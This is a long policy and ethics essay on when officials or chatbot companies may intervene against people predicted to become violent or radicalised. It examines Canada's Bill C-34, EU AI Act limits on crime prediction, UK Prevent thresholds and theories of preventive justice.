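A measure as mild as interrupting the user should not require that the violence be imminent, because that would exclude the people who have the most time to benefit from talking to someone. Suppose the interruption takes five minutes of a harmless user's time and lowers the risk of a killing by only 1%. If a victim would lose 40 years of life, the interruption is worthwhile when the user's chance of killing someone is above about 1 in 42,000. The chance would often be higher than that for someone who says he intends to kill, even allowing for jokes and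 fiction.

Section 51 requires a stated intention, so it would not apply to the 17-year-old, who has expressed only admiration. It might not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025 either, if she described scenarios without saying that she meant to carry one out. The government could fill this gap through regulations, but only for users who express such thoughts or intentions, because section 52 has the same requirement.

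Section 17 of the bill would require a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not require companies to report anyone to the police. The section sets no limit on how far in the future the harm can be, and no minimum for the risk. An officer or reviewer could reasonably suspect a very small risk, the same weakness Slobogin found in the Texas rule on future violence. The Commission will therefore have to specify how likely the harm must be, and preferably how soon.

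Section 58 would require each chatbot company to tell the Commission what criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify the police, how many times it has done so, and in what circumstances. The company would also have to publish its plan, without the circumstances of each report or other details that could harm an investigation. A company could comply by stating that it has no criteria. Even so, the public could learn more about these thresholds than the companies have disclosed voluntarily.

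Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group campaigning against the bill, argues that a company can find the conversations covered by section 51 only by monitoring all of them (*Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Epoch Times). He expects people to avoid discussing terrorism, crime or their own mental health as a result. He also worries that companies facing fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will send false positives to the police to be safe, and that officers will get private messages that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

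The bill partly answers the first objection. Under Section 12, companies need not search proactively for harmful content, although an expressed intention to kill does not always count as "harmful content" as the bill defines it. A chatbot also has to process every message to reply, so it could interrupt a conversation without storing a warning or showing it to an employee. That would burden users much less than human review. The bill does not require this approach but should, because people may talk less freely to a chatbot if they think a stranger will read what they wrote.

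Neilson's worry about the police is harder to dismiss, because the bill doesn't define a suitable crisis service and he thinks the term could include the RCMP. If the helpline passes users' names to officers, the measure is no longer mild, and the argument for omitting a test of nearness fails. The chatbot rules also lack a safeguard found in the bill's social media rules, under which companies need not adopt measures against harmful content if those measures would unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression.

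In Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled on 19 October, the minister listed freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes testimony in which the digital rights group OpenMedia urged the committee studying the bill to build protection for rights into the safety plans that companies must submit.

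The bill is not yet law, and the Commission does not exist yet. By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Most of the public argument has been about a different part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who told the House that, by the government's own estimates, appointing the Commission and producing its rules would probably take 12 to 18 months or more. Until the rules are in place, companies will have to choose their own thresholds for calling the police.

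### Pressure from lawsuits and prosecutors

Courts may consider the question of nearness before the Commission does. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California, and 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students from the school, joined them in September. The plaintiffs allege that the company was negligent in not reporting the user's chats to the police. British Columbia's government has filed its own suit. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI argued on 18 September that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. A ruling on where the cases should be heard would not settle whether a company has to report a danger that is still months away.

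Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, said Bill C-34 would make such cases easier to argue because it would give AI companies specific legal duties (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

Because of lawsuits like these, a company that thinks only about its legal costs will report too many people too early. The relatives of someone killed by a user have a strong reason to sue a company that stayed silent. A harmless user who gets a visit from the police may never learn what caused it, and has much less to gain from suing. Courts could weaken the incentive to over-report by judging a company on what it knew at the time and whether it tried gentler steps, and by not treating a later killing as proof that it should have called the police.

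American prosecutors are also asking for earlier action. On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), the prosecutors want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when someone shows interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent, and they don't want users to be able to cancel it by recasting the conversation as role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams.

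The prosecutors complained that no policy requires OpenAI to alert the police when users indicate a plan to harm others. The company says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, so the dispute is largely about plans that are not imminent or that its reviewers do not find credible. For those plans, the most useful part of the letters is the option of involving a mental health team. If an attack may be months away, the team has time to meet the person more than once, and a user who was only joking would lose far less by meeting the team than by being held in a police cell.

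## Whether a favourable balance is enough to justify the influence

Even if a measure passes the break-even rule and nobody would gain by waiting, almost all of its burden can fall on people who would never have killed anyone. In the first invented case, where each person has a 0.09% chance of killing someone, that group is about 11,090 of the 11,100 people affected. Most of the benefit goes to a stranger who would otherwise have died.

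One of the 11,090 could fairly complain that the balance is favourable only because he bears the loss. Nothing in the break-even rule answers this complaint, because the rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. John Rawls made the same complaint about utilitarianism, which he thought ignored the fact that people have separate lives.

### Who exposes whom to risk

A drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he might have hit. If the 17-year-old exposes his classmates to a risk in the same way, officials could say that he should bear the burden of removing it. But unlike the drunk driver, the boy would have to make a further decision before he could kill anybody.

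It is also doubtful that most flagged people expose anyone to risk. The 0.09% figure describes what officials know about the group. Everyone in it might have a slight tendency to kill, but it is equally possible that nine people in 10,000 are very dangerous and the rest are harmless but look the same to officials.

*Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures* (Meyerson, 2009) illustrates the problem with an example from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. Twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. One hides in a shed and the other 24 kill the guard, but the only witness is too far away to tell them apart. If a prosecutor charges one of the 25, there is a 96% chance that he is guilty. Meyerson thinks a conviction would still be unacceptable, because the evidence is about the group and not about this prisoner in particular. She argues that predictions of violence have the same defect,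 even when they are a psychiatrist's personal judgement, because that judgement relies on a comparison with earlier patients. She concludes that people who seem dangerous have a right to have the risk of error skewed in their favour, as defendants do.

Alan Dershowitz and Christopher Slobogin reply that criminal trials make mistakes too, so a society that accepts trials can't reject prevention merely because it is fallible. This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but Meyerson objects to the kind of evidence used. Her argument weakens, though, as the measure gets milder. A detective may question all 25 prisoners, knowing that one is innocent, and nobody would think he had wronged that one. Similarly, a group statistic can be a good enough reason to ask a boy how he is, even when it is a very poor reason to force him onto a course.

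The second invented case, in which someone has a 20% chance of killing, is different because the rifle and the list of names are facts about him. The 20% must still come from comparing him with other people who did such things, so Meyerson's worry still applies. But he chose to do those things and could have avoided attention by not doing them.

Officials impose risks as well. If they force all 10,009 flagged people in the invented country through a course, they can be sure that about 10,000 of them are harmless. An official who would never knowingly do this to a harmless teenager would be doing it about 10,000 times, without knowing which of the people are harmless.

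### Paying the people who bear the burden

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick partly answered the complaint about who bears the burden in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered a driver with epilepsy who might never hurt anybody. Nozick thought that others could forbid him to drive if the danger was serious enough, but had to compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by covering his taxi fares. He applied the same principle to preventive restraint, arguing that people who restrain someone to make themselves safer must compensate that person.

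The principle also tests whether the public values safety as much as it claims to. If officials pay each person £15 an hour to attend a compulsory 30-hour course, compensation alone costs about £5 million for each killing prevented in the first case. A government that refused to pay this would be admitting that it had approved the course partly because other people bore the cost.

Nozick saw some of the limits of compensation. He argued that if people could do anything to each other as long as they paid afterwards, everyone would be afraid, even if the payments were generous. Many people would fear compulsory re-education even if they knew they would be compensated. Money also can't make up for everything, and a boy who accepts £450 has not agreed to let a school decide what he values. Secret persuasion fails Nozick's test because officials can't compensate someone without telling him what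 they did.

### A system that benefits the people it exposes

Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. The right needs exceptions, since otherwise nobody could drive a car. He holds that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition because most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from cars.

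A prevention programme can also meet this standard. In the invented country of a million people, conversations that lower each flagged person's risk by 10% would prevent 0.9 killings over ten years. If each killing again takes 40 years of life and everyone is equally likely to be the victim, each resident gains about 19 minutes of life on average. If everyone is also equally likely to be flagged, each has a 1% chance of losing an hour to a conversation, an average loss of 36 seconds. Before anyone is flagged, everyone can therefore expect to gain from the programme, including the people it will later flag.

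But a real test does not flag people at random. Suppose all the flagged people come from a minority of 50,000. Each member of the minority now has a 20% chance of being flagged, so any measure that places a burden of more than about an hour and a half on a flagged person leaves members worse off on average. The other 950,000 people gain their 19 minutes and bear no burden. The break-even rule would still permit a burden of 32 hours, because the totals are the same. Hansson's condition would rule that out, and it is clearly the better guide here. Officials could satisfy it by making the measure milder, giving everyone a lesson instead, or offering the minority something it wants in return.

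An intervention is easier to justify when it responds to what someone does than when it responds only to what they believe. A rule that lets a school act when a pupil buys a rifle and lists his classmates protects every pupil, and each can avoid its burden by not doing those things. Nobody can stop holding a belief that easily, so a rule triggered by belief alone gives people much less control over whether it applies to them.

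### Chances beforehand or harm in the end

Contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives the most weight to the harmless person's complaint. It holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and usually refuse to add complaints together, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death. But they disagree about how to measure a complaint when people face only a chance of harm.

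Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges a risky policy by each person's chances beforehand, which philosophers call the ex ante view. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection but otherwise fails, so about 1,000 will die. Every child has good reason to want the second vaccine, and Frick thinks it would be odd to forbid it for the sake of fairness to them.

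Sophia Reibetanz defended the rival, ex post view in *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998). She argued that if we know a principle will badly harm somebody, that person's complaint should count in full even though nobody can say yet who it will be. This view favours the first vaccine, since dying is far worse than losing the use of a leg.

The table shows the largest burden that officials could force on the person in each of the two invented cases under each view. In the last row, the person in the second case would kill one of 1,000 pupils, and nobody knows which one. In the ex post column, the decision is treated as a general rule that officials would use often enough to be sure of saving someone.

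| | Break-even rule | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group at 0.09%, judged before the test | 32 hours | 32 hours, if the test could flag anyone equally | Almost 40 years |
| Group at 0.09%, judged after the test | 32 hours | 19 minutes | Almost 40 years |
| One person at 20%, with one named victim | 2 years | 2 years | Almost 40 years |
| One person at 20%, with 1,000 possible victims | 2 years | 17.5 hours | Almost 40 years |

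The ex ante view depends heavily on when the risks are assessed. Before the test, nobody knows who will bear the burden, so the chance of bearing it is small for everyone. Once the test has flagged someone, he is certain to lose the hour while each of his neighbours gains only 19 minutes, and on this view he can reasonably refuse. The result in the last two rows is stranger. A boy who threatens to kill one named classmate could face a measure as bad as losing two years, but if he would kill any one of 1,000 pupils, the limit falls to less than a day. The threatened death is equally bad in both cases, and not naming a victim is hardly a reason to treat him more gently.

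The ex post view avoids that result but reaches a worse one. Because it compares the victim's 40 lost years with each flagged person's burden separately, it would let officials take a year from each of 11,100 people to save one life. It does at least count the worst harm the programme does to anyone, so if one harmless person killed himself because of the course, his complaint would be as strong as the murder victim's.

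For a programme aimed at thousands of people, judging their chances before the test makes most sense, as long as officials calculate those chances separately for groups the test is more likely to flag. The ex post view is more useful as a reason to offer appeals, corrected records and compensation to people the programme harms badly. On either view, a person who is free to refuse a conversation has much less to complain about.

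### Whether people must be presumed able to choose rightly

Some legal philosophers think that calculations of this kind leave out what is wrong with prevention. Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner argue in *Preventive Justice* that the state must treat people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law, and should presume them harmless until their own conduct defeats the presumption. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), quotes R. A. Duff's summary of the traditional liberal position, on which responsible people are liable to coercion "only if and when they embark on a criminal enterprise". Officials who lock someone up for a choice he has not made treat him more like a dangerous object than a person.

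This presumption holds even if predictions are accurate, because a boy with a 90% chance of killing someone could still decide against it. Following it means that some people will decide wrongly and others will die, which is hard to defend to the victims' families. The presumption is more plausible because it no longer applies once someone starts to carry out a crime.

Kimberly Ferzan and Alec Walen would allow the state to act against some people who are responsible for their choices. According to Mayson, both hold that culpable conduct can remove a person's right against preventive interference, though the state must also show that restraining the person is reasonable and necessary. Ferzan's proposal covers "culpable aggressors" who threaten future harm, and would require the state to prove their culpability beyond reasonable doubt. The Carnegie Council's *Kim Ferzan on Preventive Justice*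 (2013) describes her proposal as a new class of preventive justice, separate from ordinary criminal law. Walen argues that someone who has committed a crime can temporarily lose the normal immunity to long-term preventive detention as part of a justified punishment.

On these views, the 0.09% group has lost nothing, because a test flagged its members for their characteristics and not for any wrongdoing. The 17-year-old has lost nothing either. Ferzan might count the boy with the rifle and the list as an aggressor if the state could prove what he meant to do with them. Walen would allow long-term detention only after a conviction, but also accepts short detention of some defendants before trial, arguing that society may ask people for "reasonably small sacrifices". That argument doesn't depend on wrongdoing, so it could support a compulsory hour with a counsellor, but not months of re-education.

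Under Mayson's parity principle, the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant to prevent unrelated future crimes than to restrain anyone else who is equally dangerous. She imagines a state that runs people's criminal records through a risk tool when they renew their driving licences, and briefly detains anyone with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, but defendants whom a Florida tool classed as high risk had the same chance of rearrest over that period, and American courts use such tools to help decide whom to detain before trial.

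Mayson rejects two arguments for detaining defendants before trial. The first is that they are probably guilty of something. She points out that fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction, and argues that the state shouldn't take away someone's liberty on the ground of guilt before proving it beyond reasonable doubt. The second is that the state becomes responsible for a crime if it had the criminal in custody and let him go. Her counterexample is a nurse who is released from quarantine after working with Ebola patients and assaults someone at home a week later. Nobody would blame the state for the assault, because it had no authority to keep her.

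Mayson is closer to Ferzan and Walen than she first appears. She accepts that a conviction may justify extra restraint, and Ferzan wants the same high standard of proof. They differ more over people who have done nothing culpable. Ferzan's and Walen's theories generally protect such people from long detention, while Mayson's parity principle would let the state detain them at whatever risk justifies detaining a defendant. Mayson does not specify that level of risk, but suggests it can't be lower than a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months.

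Parity stops officials from setting a lower risk threshold for opinions they dislike. Suppose one pupil has extreme political views, another is obsessively jealous of his former girlfriend, and each has a 5% chance of badly hurting someone. A school that orders the first to see a mentor and ignores the second needs a reason other than the first pupil's politics. A pupil's beliefs can affect which measure would work, since a debate about ideology won't help the jealous boy, but they shouldn't affect how much risk the school tolerates. But officials could satisfy parity by treating everyone equally harshly, so parity can't replace a limit on what they may do.

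### Where the quarantine comparison fails

Quarantine seems to show that the state may confine people who have done nothing wrong. Meyerson notes that every Australian jurisdiction has laws for detaining contagious people and for quarantining healthy people exposed to an infection. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1979), the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman defended the preventive detention of dangerous people by comparing it to quarantine. He argued that if innocence alone made confinement wrong, quarantine would be wrong too.

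The comparison with quarantine shows that confining an innocent person can sometimes be justified. It also suggests decent terms for confinement, because a traveller in quarantine can fairly expect a short stay, a comfortable room and compensation for lost wages. But the comparison fails when the danger comes from what somebody thinks.

A carrier can infect his neighbour while trying hard not to, so quarantining a traveller implies nothing about his character. Officials who confine the boy, however, are predicting that he will choose to do something terrible, so the presumption of responsible choice, which has no bearing on quarantine, is central to his case.

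Doctors also know when to release people from quarantine, because they can test for the infection or wait until symptoms would have appeared. No waiting period shows that a belief has become harmless, and no test for this exists, so a person confined for a belief can easily be held until he says what his jailers want to hear.

Most importantly, quarantine separates people without changing what they think. The closest equivalent for a dangerous boy is locking up the family's guns. Compulsory re-education is more like forcing a value-changing treatment on every passenger because one in 1,100 might be ill. Beliefs spread from person to person, as infections do, but people who hear a belief can think about it and reject it.

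### Applying arguments about detention to persuasion

Most of these arguments were made about detention, but the boy can walk away from an open conversation. The presumption of responsible choice favours talking to him, since giving reasons only makes sense if the listener can act on them. Duff also thinks that citizens owe each other a kind of trust, and owe reassurance when they give others cause to doubt it. He rejects this as a ground for detaining people merely because they seem dangerous, but it applies well to a conversation. A boy who tells his teacher that he admires mass killers should expect her to ask what he means, and it would be decent of him to answer, though the state may not compel him to.

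Nobody has an immunity from other people's arguments, so Ferzan's and Walen's question of whether someone has lost his immunity doesn't arise for argument. It matters more that losing protection from one kind of interference doesn't mean losing protection from every kind. For example, a state that may lock up a convicted terrorist still may not force him to recant.

Secret persuasion is harder to classify, because it leaves the boy physically free. Detention is usually the worse burden, but a prisoner knows what the state is doing to him and can argue with it. If a chatbot secretly steers the boy, he doesn't know and can't object, and the company has treated his judgement as an obstacle. The arguments of Duff, Ashworth and Zedner therefore apply to this kind of influence too. Whether the measure leaves the decision to him is a better test of whether an argument about detention carries over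 than whether he can move freely.

The objection about who bears the burden applies even to open persuasion. If a school takes aside only the pupils from one religion, those pupils bear the stigma of a measure that makes everyone safer. An hour's talk is a small burden for a pupil, but being the only one in the class whom the school suspects may be a heavy one. Giving the same lesson to the whole year group removes that unfairness, but the lesson is then less relevant to most of them.

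Persuasion can be good for the person himself, which detention almost never is. A lonely teenager may benefit from seeing a counsellor whether or not he would ever have hurt anyone. If the meetings are worth having for his own sake, he isn't being made worse off for other people's safety, and the objection at the start of this section loses its force. Officials have an obvious motive to believe that everything they do benefits the person, so they need a check. The best available is to explain honestly why they are offering help and see whether people still accept it when they are free to refuse.

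### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits the sale or use of an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests, reliability or behaviour. The ban has no exception for accurate systems or serious crimes, so a police force can't defend a prohibited system by showing that it passes the break-even rule.

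*Recital 42*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, bases it on the presumption of innocence and states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". Its examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of birth, level of debt, type of car and number of children. The number of children a person had was also among the reasons for sending people to the centres in Xinjiang.

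The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give examples of predictive systems. A police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status is presumably illegal. A tool that scores children for future violence based on the scores of their siblings and friends, and leads police to monitor them and refer them to youth care services, is probably illegal too. The ban applies to the prediction whatever measure follows it, even if a referral to youth care is well meant.

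The exceptions are wide:

- **Facts about a crime.** Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The Commission's example is two suspects who have discussed buying weapons in dark web chat groups. An officer who merely approves a computer's score would not meet this condition.
- **Other evidence.** The word "solely" allows a system that also uses something besides the profile. To prevent evasion, the Commission wants any such addition to be "real, substantial and meaningful".
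- **Other targets.** The ban does not cover predictions about places or companies, or about administrative offences such as minor traffic violations.
- **Private business.** A company falls under the ban if it predicts crimes on behalf of the police or because a law requires it to. The European Commission does not think the ban covers a company that assesses its customers to protect its own interests, where any link to crime is incidental.
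- **National security.** The Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the guidelines don't explain where national security ends and law enforcement begins, although a system sold for both purposes must comply.

These exceptions can still allow many bad predictions. The Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. OxRec assessed people already in the criminal justice system, whom the ban protects much less because there are usually verifiable facts linking them to a crime.

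The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the rules on enforcing it, so there is little experience to judge it by. Largely for this reason, most of the member states that discussed the list of banned practices with the Commission saw no need to change it yet. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so courts may read the ban differently.

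An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It left the ban on crime prediction in force and added two bans that started on 2 December. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes these as covering AI systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. More importantly here, the law delayed the safeguards, such as competent human oversight, that the Act requires for the many permitted police systems it classes as "high-risk". *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that these duties will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

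### What the ban leaves open for predictions of belief

Article 5(1)(d) covers predictions that someone will commit an offence, but does not mention predictions that someone holds, or will come to hold, an extreme belief. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) consider a police system that analyses online posts, including users' language and contacts, and labels some users "potential radicalised subjects". The Commission concedes that the system profiles people and predicts their likely future behaviour. It nevertheless lists the system as high-risk, not prohibited, and explains only why it isn't "social scoring", which a different part of Article 5 bans.

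The draft does not explain why the ban on predicting crime wouldn't apply, and two possible reasons are not very convincing. The first is that being radicalised is not itself an offence, so the system predicts a state of mind and not a crime. But police care whether someone is radicalised mainly because they fear he will commit an offence. The second is that a post counts as actual behaviour, but a post that only states an opinion reveals little else. If the draft's reading stands, police could avoid the ban by having the software predict the belief and leaving an officer to infer the crime. Until December 2027 they could do so without the high-risk safeguards, though data protection and criminal procedure law would still apply.

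Whether the ban applied to the 17-year-old's case would depend on who made the prediction and how. If police software concluded from his chats alone that he was likely to kill, the ban would probably apply. If his teacher reached the same conclusion herself, it would not, because the ban covers only AI systems. The chatbot company could probably scan his messages to enforce its own rules, but its legal position would be much weaker if the police asked it to score its users for them. The ban also does not regulate what anyone does to change his mind after a lawful prediction. Other parts of Article 5 prohibit some harmful manipulation by AI, and the European Commission thinks they may cover companion chatbots that deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

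The Commission could close the largest gap in its final guidelines by treating a label such as "radicalised" as a prediction of crime whenever police use it to decide whom to investigate. Officers could still act on a threat, a purchase or a plan, but not use software to turn a person's opinions into grounds for suspicion.

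## Running a threshold in a public programme

In Britain, where the EU's ban does not apply, teachers, nurses and police officers predict radicalisation mostly by judgement. They do so under Prevent, a counter-terrorism programme that has existed in some form since 2003. Since 2015, the law has required schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies to consider how to stop people "being drawn into terrorism". Through a scheme called Channel, local panels offer support to some of the people referred. The government publishes the tests that officials apply at each stage. Two people whose cases Prevent assessed and closed have since killed.

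### From a worried teacher to a closed case

The table gives the current tests. Most come from the Home Office's *Channel duty guidance*, updated in October 2025. The referral test is in the Home Office's *Key principles of Prevent* (2026), and the section 36 test is in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015.

| Stage | Who decides | Test | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | A teacher, nurse or other frontline worker | "concern that a person may be on a pathway that could lead to terrorism" | No referral |
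| Police screening | Specialist police officers and staff | "reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is at risk of radicalisation" | The case leaves Prevent, perhaps for another service |
| Section 36 decision | The police or the council | "reasonable grounds to believe that the individual is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism" | The same, or the police manage the case |
| Adoption | The Channel panel | A susceptibility or risk "that may be reduced through Channel support" | Another service, the police or no action |
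| Consent | The person, or a parent if the person is under 18 | "informed, explicit and freely given, without coercion or duress" | Channel closes the case, and the police consider whether to take over |
| Closure | The Channel panel | Susceptibility has "sufficiently reduced to warrant exit" | Support continues |

Suppose the 17-year-old's teacher decides to refer him. She talks to the school's safeguarding lead, gathers what she knows and fills in a national form. She doesn't have to identify an ideology. The safeguarding lead can advise her but should not screen the case out, because the Home Office wants only the police to do that.

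The police first check whether he is already under investigation. Specialist officers then search police databases and rate him with the Prevent Assessment Framework, which forces across the country have used since January 2025. If they suspect he is at risk, they ask the council, the health service and others what they know about him, and expect answers within five working days. They then use those answers to make the section 36 decision. Someone they suspect of planning a serious or imminent terrorist offence would normally go to investigators instead of Channel.

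A senior council officer chairs the panel, which always includes the police and may include social workers, teachers and mental health staff. The panel must decide at its first meeting whether to adopt the case, by majority vote if members can't agree. It may not delay the decision while it monitors the boy. The boy, his family and anyone representing him may not attend.

Because he is 17, a parent or guardian has to consent to the support. Their consent is a weak substitute for his own, since the mentor will be trying to change his mind.

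If nobody consents within three months, Channel has to close the case. The panel may assess the person again, and the police decide whether to manage them through a "police-led partnership", which uses many of the same methods as Channel. The guidance says that taking part in Channel will have no negative consequences unless evidence of a crime emerges, but it doesn't say the same about refusing. An offer of mentoring is less voluntary than it looks if the person knows that the police may take over if they refuse.

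The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) lists mentoring, theological guidance, education and careers advice among the kinds of support. In one example from the Channel guidance, a 15-year-old had planned to travel to Europe after becoming fixated on an extreme right-wing group there. Police and social workers first restricted the pupil's travel. A mentor then discussed the ideology with the pupil, the parents received internet safety training, and the school offered pastoral care. The mentor later returned for a few sessions, partly to check whether the pupil was only pretending to cooperate.

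After closing a case, the panel reviews it at least twice, at 6 and 12 months. The reviews include police checks and a call to whoever made the referral.

### How sure, and of what

A standard of proof sets how sure an official must be of something, and a risk threshold sets how great the risk must be. Prevent's tests get stricter mainly by raising the standard of proof, from concern to suspicion to belief. But the police need only believe that the boy is "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism", which could describe a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Slobogin found the same weakness in the Texas death penalty law.

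The tests also set no time period or minimum severity. Channel covers people at risk of supporting terrorism as well as those at risk of killing. How soon harm might occur matters mainly at the highest level of risk, where the police take over from Channel because the danger is imminent.

The referral test is looser still, because a teacher can almost never rule out that a pupil "may" be on a pathway that "could" lead to terrorism. The Home Office intends this, and tells staff that an unnecessary referral is far better than missing someone who needs support. That would be sensible if a referral led only to a conversation with the safeguarding lead, but it also starts a police check and creates a record.

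The panel's test is better in one respect, since it covers whether Channel might reduce the risk, which the earlier tests leave out. The Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025), an internal document published by the public inquiry into the Southport attack, criticises staff for considering benefit before the panel stage. It found that some of them asked what a referral would add for someone who already had support, when they should have asked whether that person was at risk. Its reason is that no other service assesses the risk of terrorism. But the staff had a point, because there is no reason to burden anyone with a referral that would add nothing useful, not even information.

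Wording this loose lets other factors shift the threshold. The review drew on 17 focus groups and more than 50 documents, mostly from people who run Prevent or work closely with it. Some staff dismissed a danger as "just a mental health issue". Some police officers insisted on seeing an ideology, although the law doesn't require one. Frontline workers felt less confident dealing with Islamist extremism than with the extreme right, so they may have wanted more evidence before referring someone. Heavy workloads also affected decisions.

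The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) reports that 159 panels in England and Wales are discussing more borderline cases, which makes inconsistent decisions more likely. It recommends that the Home Office agree "a unified view of case thresholds".

### The latest figures

The next edition of the Home Office's *Individuals referred to Prevent* will cover the year to March 2026. The latest published figures run to September 2025.

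| | Referrals | Adopted by Channel | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2025 | 8,778 | 1,472 | 17% |
| Year to September 2025 | 10,293 | 1,810 | 18% |

The first row comes from a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The two years overlap by six months, so adding them together would count some referrals twice. The fairer comparison is with the year to September 2024. Referrals rose by 39% from 7,408, according to SACPA's *Extreme rightwing referrals to Prevent rise 42% amid record anti-terror reporting* (2026), and the share adopted rose from 11%, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*.

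Older figures are hard to compare with these because panels now count adoptions differently. A panel now has to adopt a suitable case even before the person has consented, so the 1,810 adoptions include people who went on to refuse support. The Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) gives totals since 2015 of more than 66,000 referrals, over 12,850 cases that panels considered, and just over 5,700 people who consented to support, or about one person for every 12 referrals.

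### Why a case that nobody adopts isn't a false positive

About 82% of referrals in the latest year did not lead to adoption. A case can end this way for reasons other than the person being harmless, so the figure is not Prevent's error rate. The police may think the person is too dangerous for Channel. The person may also need a psychiatrist more than a mentor, or be planning violence unrelated to terrorism.

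Adoption doesn't show that someone was dangerous either. Very few people with extreme beliefs attack anyone, so most of the 1,810 would probably have hurt nobody, even without support. The adoption rate measures how often the police and the panels agree with the people who make referrals. To estimate the rate of false positives, researchers would have to follow everybody for years.

Axel Rudakubana's case shows how misleading the adoption rate can be. Prevent never adopted it, so in the statistics it looks the same as a referral made because a teacher misheard a child's joke.

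### Axel Rudakubana and the missing ideology

On 29 July 2024, Rudakubana, then 17, killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport and tried to kill ten other people. School staff had referred him to Prevent three times between December 2019 and April 2021, when he was 13 and 14. They reported, among other things, that he had looked up school shootings and a terrorist attack at London Bridge. The police closed all three cases before they reached a panel.

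According to the thresholds review, a rapid government inquiry into those decisions found that officers had mostly followed the policies of the time, but might have put too much weight on ideology. The inquiry also found that intelligence staff, whose job was to check for live investigations, sometimes recommended closing a case, which could sway the officers who had to decide.

In *Lessons for Prevent*, his 2025 review of this case and the murder of an MP, Lord Anderson, then the interim Independent Prevent Commissioner, wrote that an extreme ideology is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition" for entering Prevent or Channel. The Home Office quoted him in its new principles in February 2026, which state that nobody needs to identify a clear ideology to make or adopt a referral. The Home Office waited for the Southport Inquiry's recommendations before answering Anderson. The Inquiry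 published its first report in April, and the Home Secretary replied to him on 30 June. Two days later, Civil Service World's *Home Office creates cross-government taskforce to bolster Prevent programme* (2026) reported that a new group of departments would work on the programme.

Removing the requirement for an ideology lowers the threshold for a large group of people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 56% of referrals in the latest figures had no identified ideology and that panels adopted 7% of them. Based on the totals, panels must have adopted about 31% of the other referrals. If they adopted referrals with no identified ideology at that same rate, they would take on about 1,400 more cases a year, an increase of more than three-quarters.

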